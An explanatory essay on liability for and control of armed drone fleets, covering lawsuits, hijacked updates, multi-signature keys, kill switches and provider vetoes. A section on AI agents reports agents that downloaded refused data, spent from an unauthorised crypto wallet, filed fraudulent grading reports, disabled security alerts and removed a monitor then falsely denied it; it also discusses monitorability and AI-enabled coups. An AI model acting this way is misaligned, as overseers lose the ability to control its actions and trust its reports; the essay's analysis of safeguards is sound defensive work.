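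The defence comes from Boyle, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required that design. The defence protects a contractor from a claim over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers the contractor knew about.

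In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to widen that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 an Afghan man secretly working for the Taliban, whose employer was a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, killing five people and wounding 17. An Army investigation found that Fluor had supervised him poorly. He had built the bomb with borrowed tools he did not need for his job, and on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured in the blast, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this link to combat was not enough to block a claim over conduct the government had neither ordered nor authorised. It sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was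 liable.

The majority borrowed an example from Boyle that suits software well. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool, the manufacturer still has to build it safely. Similarly, if the United States lent the drones and its military asked only for a working video link, the provider would still have to ensure that the repair did not reactivate an attack routine. The provider would have a much better defence if the military had approved a detailed specification that included the routine and the provider had warned of the danger, but almost none if it had sent an unapproved update.

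Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that such trials draw judges and juries into military decisions. He expected Fluor to blame the Army for letting the bomber onto the base and to demand sensitive documents to prove it. A drone provider would probably also blame the military and seek similar documents, arguing that the military skipped a ground test or flew in an area full of jammers. This is a serious drawback, but without such trials a contractor could ignore its instructions and leave the injured to bear the loss.

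Hencely was an American soldier suing in an American court. A trader from the market would have to find a lawyer abroad and might have to persuade the judge not to send the case to the country where the crash happened. A judge who kept the case might still apply that country's law. If the customer was a foreign ministry rather than the US government, the provider probably could not use the Boyle defence, because that defence exists to protect US federal interests.

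### Where the injured could turn

| Claim against | Where | Main obstacle | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN | The mission's claims board | Six-month deadline, low limit, no independent judge | Best chance of quick payment |
| The lending state | Its own courts | Proving that the ministry controlled the update | Fair, but slow |
| The force commander | A criminal court in the commander's home country | No crime by a subordinate | Poor |
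| The provider | Courts in its home country | Cost, distance and access to technical records | Good if no government approved the faulty change |

Injured people mostly cannot sue the UN, its peacekeepers or the lending state in the host country's courts, because all of them have some form of immunity there. The provider may have no immunity, but a local judgment is worth little if the company has no property in the country. Some lending states also restrict claims in their own courts. The main American law that lets people sue the federal government excludes injuries that happen abroad, so if the United States had lent the drone, the injured might have to rely on a voluntary payment.

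The relatives of the three men from Srebrenica waited 18 years for their final ruling, so most people with hospital bills would begin with the UN's claims board. Before accepting its offer, they should check whether they must give up their other claims, because a payment of a few thousand dollars could end a much stronger case against the provider.

Any court case would depend on records showing which software version the drone was running, who approved it and who tested it. The provider and the ministry hold most of those records, and each has a reason to blame the other. A lending agreement could require both to send copies to the UN before the drones arrive and after every update, so that the UN would already have the evidence if someone were hurt.

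## How could a government lose control of a drone network, and what helps it keep control?

A government can lose control of its drones because they stop responding to it or because they start following instructions it did not give. Most of the recorded failures made drones temporarily unusable, and very few put them under another commander. Before a court can decide who is responsible for a crash, it must know who, if anyone, was in command of the drone and whether that person had the right to give orders.

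### A broken link

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink failed. Two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour because their operators could not reach them. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) based this account on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the tests. The outage affected millions of other users around the world, so nobody seems to have aimed it at the Navy.

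Heavy traffic can also overload a link. A Navy safety report on tests in April 2025 found that Starlink struggled when operators ran several boats and flying drones at once, because controlling them takes a lot of data. The report also attributed the problems to radios and a network system from two other suppliers. A link that works well for one drone may therefore fail for a fleet, so a ministry that buys a backup link has to test it with every drone connected.

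Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. His argument is reasonable for boats, which can float until the signal returns, but less so for aircraft, which can run out of fuel before then.

An enemy can also spoof a drone by sending false navigation signals, so the autopilot steers off course while its own readings look correct. Iran claimed in 2011 that its hackers had used GPS to bring down an American RQ-170 stealth drone. American officials blamed a malfunction at the time, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. *Unmanned, uncompromised* (Sai, 2024) cites the episode to argue for better network security. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania gave details in May 2026 of how Russia was steering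 Ukraine's drones onto allied territory. Spoofing gives an attacker some influence over where a drone flies, but it does not give access to the software or control of the weapons.

### A false update

In late October 2026 the German company Quantum Systems found that hackers had broken into its network. Ukraine and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, use its Vector reconnaissance drones. The hackers had put malicious code on the company's update server, disguised as a new version of Qbase, the program that crews use to plan flights. According to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), which draws on reporting by Der Spiegel, the false update spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers before an inspection found it, but it did not reach any drones.

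The Bundeswehr stopped flying all drones made by Quantum Systems, as Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) also reported. The company said it had contained the threat and that operators had faced no risk. Even so, the hackers caused the Bundeswehr to ground the drones without tampering with any of them. An army that cannot tell whether its drones' software is genuine has to ground them, and the break-in at one supplier raised that doubt for several customers at once.

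Militarnyi does not mention whether the false update carried a valid signature, which would have got it past a customer's automatic check.

Attacks on Russian volunteer projects had similar effects. After intruders broke into the servers behind 1001, the altered software for Chinese consumer drones, the group that runs it told its service centres to stop using their terminals. Shakirov estimates that the pause could slow Russia's conversions by 500 to 560 drones a day. Ukraine's military intelligence claimed a larger success against another project's servers, saying in the Kyiv Post that Russian forces then lost access to their drones. Shakirov describes what appears to be the same attack, in February 2024, but reports only that users could not update their drone controllers. His version is more believable, because a drone that already has its software can usually fly without the update server.

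Hackers may also attack the systems that commanders use to interpret drone data. In 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of targeting Delta, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield. The malware was designed to steal information, and Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, as The Record reported. An intruder who could alter Delta's data might do more damage than one who stole it, by showing crews a false target.

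None of these intruders is known to have taken command of a drone in flight.

### A provider acting alone

A provider can also cut off a service on its own initiative, as SpaceX reportedly did near Kherson in 2022. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a member of Congress, wrote to Elon Musk that SpaceX might be withholding satellite communications from US forces in Taiwan, possibly in breach of its contracts. SpaceX disputed this, and Reuters could not determine whether the troops had since received the service. Both cases concerned refusing or withdrawing a service, and no provider is known to have given a state's armed drones a new task on its own initiative.

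### Rival commanders

Suppose a general arrests the defence minister who controls the hypothetical fleet of 200 armed drones. The minister's deputy escapes abroad, and both the deputy and the general claim to command the fleet. A drone can check whether an order has a valid signature, but not whether the person giving it has the constitutional right to command. The general can therefore take control of the fleet by winning over or threatening the people who hold the signing keys.

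The best-known examples of this problem involve nuclear weapons. In August 1991 plotters detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Crimea for three days and cut his communications, including the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. One of the plotters, the defence minister, had a briefcase of his own. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use them. With enough time, however, engineers who have physical possession of a weapon, including a drone, may be able to replace its lock.

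A disagreement between allies could also disrupt control of a shared drone fleet. In March 2011 Germany withdrew its crew members from NATO surveillance aircraft over the Mediterranean to stay out of the war in Libya. NATO kept the aircraft flying with crews from other members. It could plan for the change because the aircraft had people on board and Germany acted openly. If one coalition member held the only signing key for a shared drone fleet, its departure could leave the others unable to update the drones.

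It is hard to find a clear case of two rival governments commanding the same drones, but such a case may have gone unreported, since both sides fly drones in some civil wars, including Sudan's.

### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out a task in many steps. A provider might use one to write an update, test it and prepare it for release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a series of cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. None of these agents controlled a weapon or a drone.

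*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models went ahead despite doubts in their recorded reasoning about whether they should. A model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

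The four cases OpenAI added that week all took place in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. A failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, but the delay alone would matter a great deal in a drone network, because an armed fleet could fly many missions in two months with an unauthorised change in place.

Two further incidents more closely resemble the work of preparing an update. On 3 October an agent repairing a system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and took this to cover the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program to a new setting had removed the program's link to a monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI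 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered keeping the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

The same mistake could reach the 200 drones. An engineer might ask an agent to make the new flood-search version match version 7, which still allows weapon release. The agent would then remove the new version's block on weapon release and report that the two versions match. Nobody would have attacked the system or disobeyed an order, and every signature on the update would be genuine.

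One response is to have a monitor, often another AI model, review each step an agent takes and block harmful ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks how well this works in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning before they act. The institute also reported in December that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

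During an AISI test of hacking skills, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. OpenAI likewise cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and watched them more closely. A drone provider can similarly restrict an agent by letting it prepare an update but giving it no signing key, no access to the update server and no way to alter the records of its work.

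### Who signs an update

A state can protect itself from both false updates and a provider acting alone by holding its own signing key. The provider signs each new version of the software, then the ministry tests it and adds a second signature. The drones reject any version that lacks either signature, so a thief who breaks into the provider would still need the ministry's key to install a false update.

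This arrangement lets the provider block any repair by refusing to sign, so the ministry should be able to reinstall an earlier approved version with its own signature alone. The ministry's signature also offers little protection if officials approve updates without checking them. For example, two separate teams can build the program from the same source code and compare the results. If the copies differ, somebody may have altered one of them, though a match does not prove that the source code is safe.

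The ministry must also decide who holds its key. Suppose one officer holds it and, to use invented figures, there is a 2% chance at any moment that an enemy has bribed, threatened or hacked that officer, and a 10% chance that the officer is ill, travelling or out of reach. An enemy then has a 2% chance of getting a false update approved, and a genuine update has a 10% chance of being delayed.

Now suppose five officers each hold a key, and the drones accept an update signed by any three. An enemy has to control at least three officers. If each officer has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three officers from five. Adding the chances of four or five brings it to about 0.008%, or roughly 1 in 13,000. Approval fails if at least three officers are absent. If each has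 a 10% chance of being absent, the same calculation gives about a 0.9% chance of failure.

Other rules trade one risk for the other:

| Signatures needed | Enemy controls enough officers | Too few officers available |
|---|---|---|
| The only officer | 2% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

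Requiring approval from three of five officers is better than relying on one, both for preventing false updates and for avoiding delays to genuine ones. Requiring all five to approve would make a false update almost impossible but would delay two in five genuine updates.

The safest way to apply the rule is to give each officer a separate key and have the drone count the valid signatures. Some systems instead split one key into five shares and rebuild it from any three. This suits older drones that can check only one signature, but rebuilding the key briefly puts all of it on one computer, where an intruder could copy it.

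### How one shared provider undoes the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the officers are independent, so compromising one brings an enemy no closer to compromising another. In practice, all five may approve updates through an app from the same company. Anyone who broke into that company could produce all the signatures, so a 1% chance of a break-in raises the total chance of a false approval to about 1.01%, roughly 130 times the figure for independent officers. Adding more officers who use the same app does not reduce this risk. The app can also fail without an attack. A 1% chance of an outage would roughly double the chance that a genuine update is delayed, from 0.9% to 1.8%.

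The ministry could ensure that no company serves more than two of the officers. Suppose two companies serve two officers each, a third serves one, and each company has an independent 1% chance of a break-in. A single break-in then produces at most two signatures, and the chance of a false approval falls to about 0.15%. That is still much higher than 0.008%, but far lower than if one company served all the officers.

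Five honest officers may also all approve the same bad update if they rely on one test report written by the provider. The customers of Quantum Systems were separate organisations, but several of them still received the false Qbase version from one server. At least one of the five officers should therefore rely on tests that the provider did not run. All five could also be unavailable at once, for example if they work in the same building and an enemy bombs it.

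### Permissions that expire

Cancelling a stolen key requires a message to reach every drone, including those that an enemy is jamming. A permit that expires on its own needs no such message. The ministry signs a permit that lets a drone release weapons for, say, 24 hours, and the drone locks its weapons if no new permit arrives in that time. A thief who copies a permit at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average.

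After a coup, expiry gives the rivals less to fight over. Even if the general in the earlier example held all the airfields, the weapons would be locked the next day unless three of the five officers signed. It helps if the officers belong to different institutions and the law names their replacements, since the general will probably try to arrest them.

Expiry also gives an enemy a new way to attack, because anyone who can jam the fleet for 24 hours can disarm it. A country under invasion would therefore want longer permits, or permits that crews could carry to the aircraft by hand. The drone also needs its own clock, because if it takes the time from GPS, a spoofer could turn the clock back and make an old permit valid again. The permit should cover only weapons and sensitive missions, so that a drone whose permit has expired can still navigate and land.

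### What coded locks on nuclear weapons can teach

The United States has faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when it began keeping nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. In a war, allied pilots would have carried some of them, and American officials worried that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might use one without the president's approval. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the American weapons there, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

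Several nuclear weapons safeguards would suit armed drones. The lock is inside the weapon, so taking over the aircraft is not enough to use it. The weapon stays locked by default, so a lost message leaves it safe. At least two people must take part in handling or launching it, which makes it harder for one person to act alone. But the codes only establish that an order is genuine. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, whereas requiring three of five officers to agree divides the decision among them.

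Drones are harder to lock than nuclear weapons, which can stay in storage for decades and don't get new software every month. An armed drone may fly daily, so crews will notice every delay the lock causes and look for ways around it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that for years the US Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would never slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Either way, commanders who fear acting too late have a strong reason to weaken a lock, and the ministry should check periodically that nobody has done so.

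Kennedy's locks also show how much power the holder of the code has. An allied country could have the aircraft, the pilot and the weapon on its own soil and still be unable to use the weapon without the code from Washington. A state that buys armed drones with a lock controlled by the provider or the exporting government is in the same position. It may have good reasons to accept this dependence, but it should know about it before signing the contract.

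### Who can stop the fleet

A ministry that has lost control of its drones will want a single command that stops them all, but an enemy who steals the shutdown key can use that command too. The enemy could ground the fleet an hour before an attack or, if the command cuts the engines in flight, drop 200 aircraft on whatever is below them.

The number of officers who must agree to use the command follows from the earlier table. If any one of the five could order a shutdown, somebody would nearly always be available, but there would be a 9.6% chance that an enemy controlled at least one of them. If two had to agree, the chance that an enemy controlled enough officers would drop to 0.4%, and the chance that too few were available would be only 0.05%. It therefore seems sensible to require two of five to recall the fleet, so that one captured officer cannot do it alone, and three of five to install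 new software or unlock weapons, because arming drones should be harder than stopping them.

Limits on the grounding command also help. It should make a drone lock its weapons and fly to a safe landing place, and never cut its engine in the air. Each command could cover one group of drones, so that a single theft would let an attacker ground 40 drones instead of 200. It could also expire after a few hours unless officers renewed it. These limits would leave a defending army with part of its fleet, but officers would still need a slower way to ground every drone in case they had all received the same harmful update.

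### When a drone loses contact

Engineers have to decide in advance what a drone does when its link fails, because nobody can tell it afterwards. Each option suits some missions and is dangerous in others:

| What the drone does | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circles and waits | Short outages | It runs low on fuel, and an enemy can shoot it down |
| Returns to base | The base is safe and navigation works | Spoofing leads it astray, or a rival now holds the base |
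| Lands at once | Small drones over open ground | It comes down on people or in enemy hands |
| Finishes the task | Mapping a road or delivering medicine | The situation may have changed, and nobody can call it back |

An armed drone that loses contact with its operators should first lock its weapons. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had a narrower rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not choose new targets by itself after losing contact. The drone could then circle for perhaps ten minutes and try a second radio link. If that failed, it would fly to one of several landing places the crew had chosen before take-off, along a route air traffic controllers already knew. To guard against false GPS signals, it should compare its GPS position with its motion sensors and with landmarks. After a coup, or in a coalition, the choice of landing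 place also determines who ends up with the aircraft.

A more autonomous drone depends less on the link to its operator. A converted drone that can finish mapping a flooded valley without a signal is more useful than one that turns back. The same independence is dangerous in an armed drone, because an operator who sees a mistake cannot stop the drone without a signal.

### Overrides, records and drills

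Crews need a local override that lets them regain control of a drone without relying on a distant server. It might be a direct radio link from the nearest station or a physical switch on a parked aircraft. Since anyone who captures the station also captures the override, the override should only be able to make the drone safer, by locking its weapons or bringing it down. An interlock that only a person on the ground can close protects against more of these failures than any other safeguard, whether a thief, a provider, a general or an AI agent changed the software.

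Logs help investigators find out what happened. No log is completely tamper-proof, but engineers can make tampering obvious by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so several institutions should hold copies. In the OpenAI case, the agent falsely said it had not removed the monitor. If an agent preparing a drone update made a similar claim, investigators could disprove it using a log the agent could not edit.

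A ministry has to test these safeguards to know whether they work. In a drill, officers would recall the fleet without warning, with one officer deliberately out of reach and the main satellite link switched off. If 188 of the 200 drones landed where they should, eight landed somewhere else and four did not respond, the ministry could ground those four until engineers found out why the command failed.

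## Should a provider be able to make weapons peaceful against a government's wishes?

Keys held by several officers, locks on the aircraft and shared logs all make it harder for a software provider to change a state's drones without permission. Anyone who expects a government to misuse its drones might regret this, because a provider that could disarm the fleet might save many lives. Whether it should have that power depends on what it would do with it, and public arguments often confuse four different acts:

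| Act | What the provider does | What the ministry knows | Example with the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | Declines the work | That it must find another supplier | The company will not write software for armed drones |
| Open limit | Sells the software, but the contract prohibits some uses | The terms, before it signs | No missile may be fired without a crew's approval |
| Built-in refusal | Sells software that will not do certain things, and tells the buyer | The refusal, which it can test before buying | The software will not release a missile within 500 metres of a hospital |
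| Unilateral change | Alters or cuts off a system in service without the state's agreement | Nothing until it happens, or too little to prepare | An update blocks every missile overnight |

If a provider programs a drone to refuse some orders and hides this from the ministry buying it, the refusal should be treated as a unilateral change, even if it was in the software at delivery, because the ministry learns of it only when something stops working.

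Google refused to sell when it decided not to seek more work after Project Maven. SpaceX's reported shutdown near Kherson was a unilateral change. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was an open limit, although the appeals court also gave weight to refusals built into Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, moved between several of these acts in a podcast interview. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he feared "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight, and also that a rogue developer could "poison the model". The first fear is of an unexpected refusal and the second is of sabotage, but the negotiations were about contract terms.

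### Reasons to let a provider set limits

Engineers often know better than the buyer where their software fails. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that even the best current models are not yet dependable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He still thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing its operational expertise.

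This is a good reason for an open limit or a built-in refusal while a fault lasts. It can also justify refusing to sell a product that isn't ready. It is a weak reason for a unilateral change, because a provider that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the ministry, which can ground the drones. The provider's engineers may know how often a model mistakes a tractor for a tank without knowing what will happen to a village if the drones stay on the ground.

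Technical knowledge also supports only part of Anthropic's position. Amodei defended the limit on mass surveillance mainly by appealing to democratic values. He pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. That may be a persuasive reason to change the law, but engineers have no special authority on whether to change it.

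A second reason is conscience. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over similar concerns after her company made its own deal with the Pentagon. The law sometimes punishes suppliers who ignore such doubts. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two businessmen to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, knowing that it was used to kill prisoners in concentration camps. A supplier that can be found guilty of helping with a crime must be free to refuse that help.

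Conscience is therefore a reason to refuse a sale or to set limits that a buyer can reject. It is also a reason to stop writing updates, once the provider has given the ministry enough notice to replace it. But wanting no part in a war does not give a provider the right to decide how somebody else fights it, and a provider that changed the weapons unilaterally would be doing that.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), five civil liberties, legal and industry groups supported Anthropic in the California case with a related argument about free speech. People at Anthropic decided what Claude will say and refuse, so the groups consider those decisions a form of expression, like an editor's choice of articles. In their view, the government cannot force a company to remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. They also stress that the Pentagon had accepted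 the limits when it began using Claude.

The comparison works fairly well for a language model's built-in refusals and for a company's public defence of its terms. It is less convincing for drone software, because code that stops a missile from launching is more like a safety catch than an article. It also doesn't justify unilateral changes, since a newspaper can choose what to print tomorrow but has no right to alter copies it has already sold.

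Limits might also prevent atrocities when the law fails. A government can change its laws, ignore them or act before any court can stop it. A provider that refuses to sell to a government with a record of massacres makes the next one harder, but only if other companies also refuse. In the American dispute, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. An open limit does not stop a government willing to break its contract. A built-in refusal can stop a crime that its designers foresaw, but if an unforeseen crime has already begun, a unilateral change may be the provider's only way to stop it.

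### Reasons to leave the decision to governments

The US government's main argument concerned accountability for war, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. When an appeals court let the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic stand in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, similarly said that control of operations "can’t rest with a private permission structure", as reported in O’Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*.

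Amodei accepted much of this. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) states that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. AFPI accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects instead to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The two sides therefore agreed that a company may refuse to sell and should not run operations, but disagreed about whether a company that does sell may openly limit how its product is used.

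An open limit is a veto only if the government has no other supplier. Judge Lin noted in March, in a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that even Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch suppliers. But until shortly before the dispute, Claude had been the only AI model approved for classified work. A term that would be harmless with four suppliers gives a company real power if it is the only one. Michael concluded the same and said he wanted all the main companies on the same terms, "because I need redundancy". This also applies to a built-in refusal, which a buyer with several suppliers can turn down. A unilateral change is different because the company makes a military decision for the state without giving it a chance to choose another supplier first.

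The argument from accountability is also weaker outside democracies. Many governments that buy armed drones never face a fair election, and even an elected government may keep its strikes secret from voters. Companies therefore have good reason to be careful about whom they sell to, but this does not make the companies accountable.

Armed forces also need equipment they can rely on. After the American raid in January that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had been used in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the Pentagon's access. He later said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". In the opinion quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable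 to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Thayer adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Commanders can plan around a limit they know about, such as a missile's range, so a refusal to sell or a contract term causes no surprise in battle. Built-in refusals are harder to assess. A coded rule against attacks within 500 metres of a hospital has a clear boundary, but a language model trained to refuse "autonomous attacks" might also refuse to help shoot down an incoming drone. The provider would have to let the ministry test many borderline cases before anyone relied on the model. A unilateral change by the provider does the most damage to trust, because if a company had once disarmed a customer's drones, even for a good reason, all its other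 customers would have to wonder whether it might disarm theirs for some other reason.

The third objection is that enemies exploit delay. Michael described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to identify it by eye. He also described a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep at their base. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. People familiar with the administration claimed that Amodei, asked about the missile, said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false", and sources close to the company said it had offered an exception for missile defence, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

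Whoever is right about that conversation, a limit that requires a phone call is useless in a 90-second emergency. But both of Michael's examples involve destroying incoming weapons, so they are much weaker grounds for letting software choose which people to kill in a town, where a mistaken attack cannot be undone and a delay may do less harm. In its January memorandum on AI strategy, as quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, the Pentagon declared more broadly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Amodei disputes this for autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and neither side published measurements that would settle the disagreement.

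The harm from delay also differs between the four acts. A refusal to sell may set a programme back by months, and a rival could move ahead in that time. A contract term doesn't slow anyone who already has another way to do the job. An enemy who learns of a built-in refusal can exploit it, for example by parking rocket launchers beside a hospital, although enemies already face a similar temptation under the law of war. A unilateral change could leave troops undefended in the middle of a battle.

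### The power to disarm is also the power to redirect

If the invented fleet's provider can send an update that blocks every missile, it can use the same signing key and server to send one that fires them at new targets. Whether today's engineers are trustworthy is only part of the question, because the same power would pass to the next chief executive, a new owner after a takeover, a thief who copied the key, and any government able to threaten the staff. With an invented 2% chance of misuse each year, the chance of at least one misuse over the fleet's 20 years in service would be about 33%.

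*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a political version of this worry. Coup plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev soon collapsed. Military AI could remove that obstacle by doing the soldiers' work. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems made openly loyal to a leader, systems given secret loyalties by their developers, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. These are arguments about what could happen, since nobody is known to have seized a country this way.

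A hidden function that makes weapons peaceful is a secret loyalty too, even if its designers serve a good cause. An inspector who found it could not be sure what else it might do or whom it would obey. If the public came to accept benevolent back doors, plotters could more easily explain away their own.

The paper supports some limits on what military AI will do. It recommends that developers and governments make rules against using AI to help with a coup, and train systems to follow them. The symmetry argument mostly does not apply to a built-in refusal of this kind, provided that the provider discloses it and keeps no way to change it later. The designers choose the rule before anyone knows which side it will hurt, and have no decision to make afterwards. They could still hide an exception for themselves, so someone outside the company has to inspect the software.

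### A power only to disable

Engineers could give a provider less than full control by fitting each drone with a separate circuit that can cut the firing line but cannot restore it, and that has no connection to navigation or targeting. A thief who captured the controls to that circuit could stop the missiles but could not turn the fleet on its owners, which is the worst outcome.

Disabling drones can still favour one side. Suppose that after a disputed election, 120 of the 200 drones are with units loyal to the elected government and 80 are with officers planning a coup. Someone who disabled the 120 would leave the plotters with the only armed drones in the country. The engineers could prevent this by making the circuit work only on the whole fleet at once, but disarming all 200 drones would help an invading army.

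The objection therefore matters less when a state would lose little by being disarmed. A country with a hostile neighbour has strong reasons to reject a foreign company's off switch. A UN mission that has borrowed armed drones mainly to watch a ceasefire line might accept one, since the cameras would still work after the weapons were shut off, particularly if the warring parties trusted the drones more as a result.

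### When the order or the government is unlawful

A rule against unilateral changes is hardest to defend when a government uses its weapons to commit crimes. Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave office and orders the drones to fire on the crowd outside parliament. The argument that elected governments are accountable for war no longer applies to him, and he has no right to expect the drones to work reliably when he orders a massacre.

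Soldiers already face the problem of whether to obey a government's order. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court treats an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a soldier who carries it out cannot use the order as a defence. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. In 1956 Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were returning from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. An Israeli court convicted several of the men, and the judge wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a kind of black flag flying above it. Other officers under the same orders had let villagers go home.

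A provider that refuses to sell, insists on an open limit or builds in a disclosed refusal is declining to take part, much as those officers did. A unilateral change goes further and is closer to what Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, did during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. He landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. The Army gave him a medal for it 30 years later.

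Thompson could see the bodies, intervened openly in one place, reported what had happened and remained subject to military justice. An engineer hundreds of kilometres away might see only a target list and a news report, either of which could be false. A single update could also disarm drones guarding the border as well as those over the crowd. If two rivals both claimed to have won the election, the company would have to decide which of them was the government, and it could have a conflict of interest if one was offering to renew its contract.

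Autonomy makes the problem worse because it removes people who might refuse an order. When a crew has to approve each attack, firing on a crowd requires many people to agree. If 200 drones each had a crew and a fifth of the crews refused, 40 drones would not fire, and the refusals might persuade other crews to stop. If one officer can launch every drone and the software chooses the targets, only that officer can refuse. This is a strong reason to keep crews, or to build in a disclosed block on attacking unarmed crowds, although recognition models make mistakes and a government could try to remove the block.

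If those safeguards failed, a provider could still warn the crews, the courts and the public, and stop all further work. Suppose it could also block the missiles. Many people would excuse the provider for doing so if the crime were obvious and about to happen, no court could act in time, and the change affected only the drones over the city and expired within hours. They would excuse a neighbour who broke down a door to reach a child in a fire for similar reasons.

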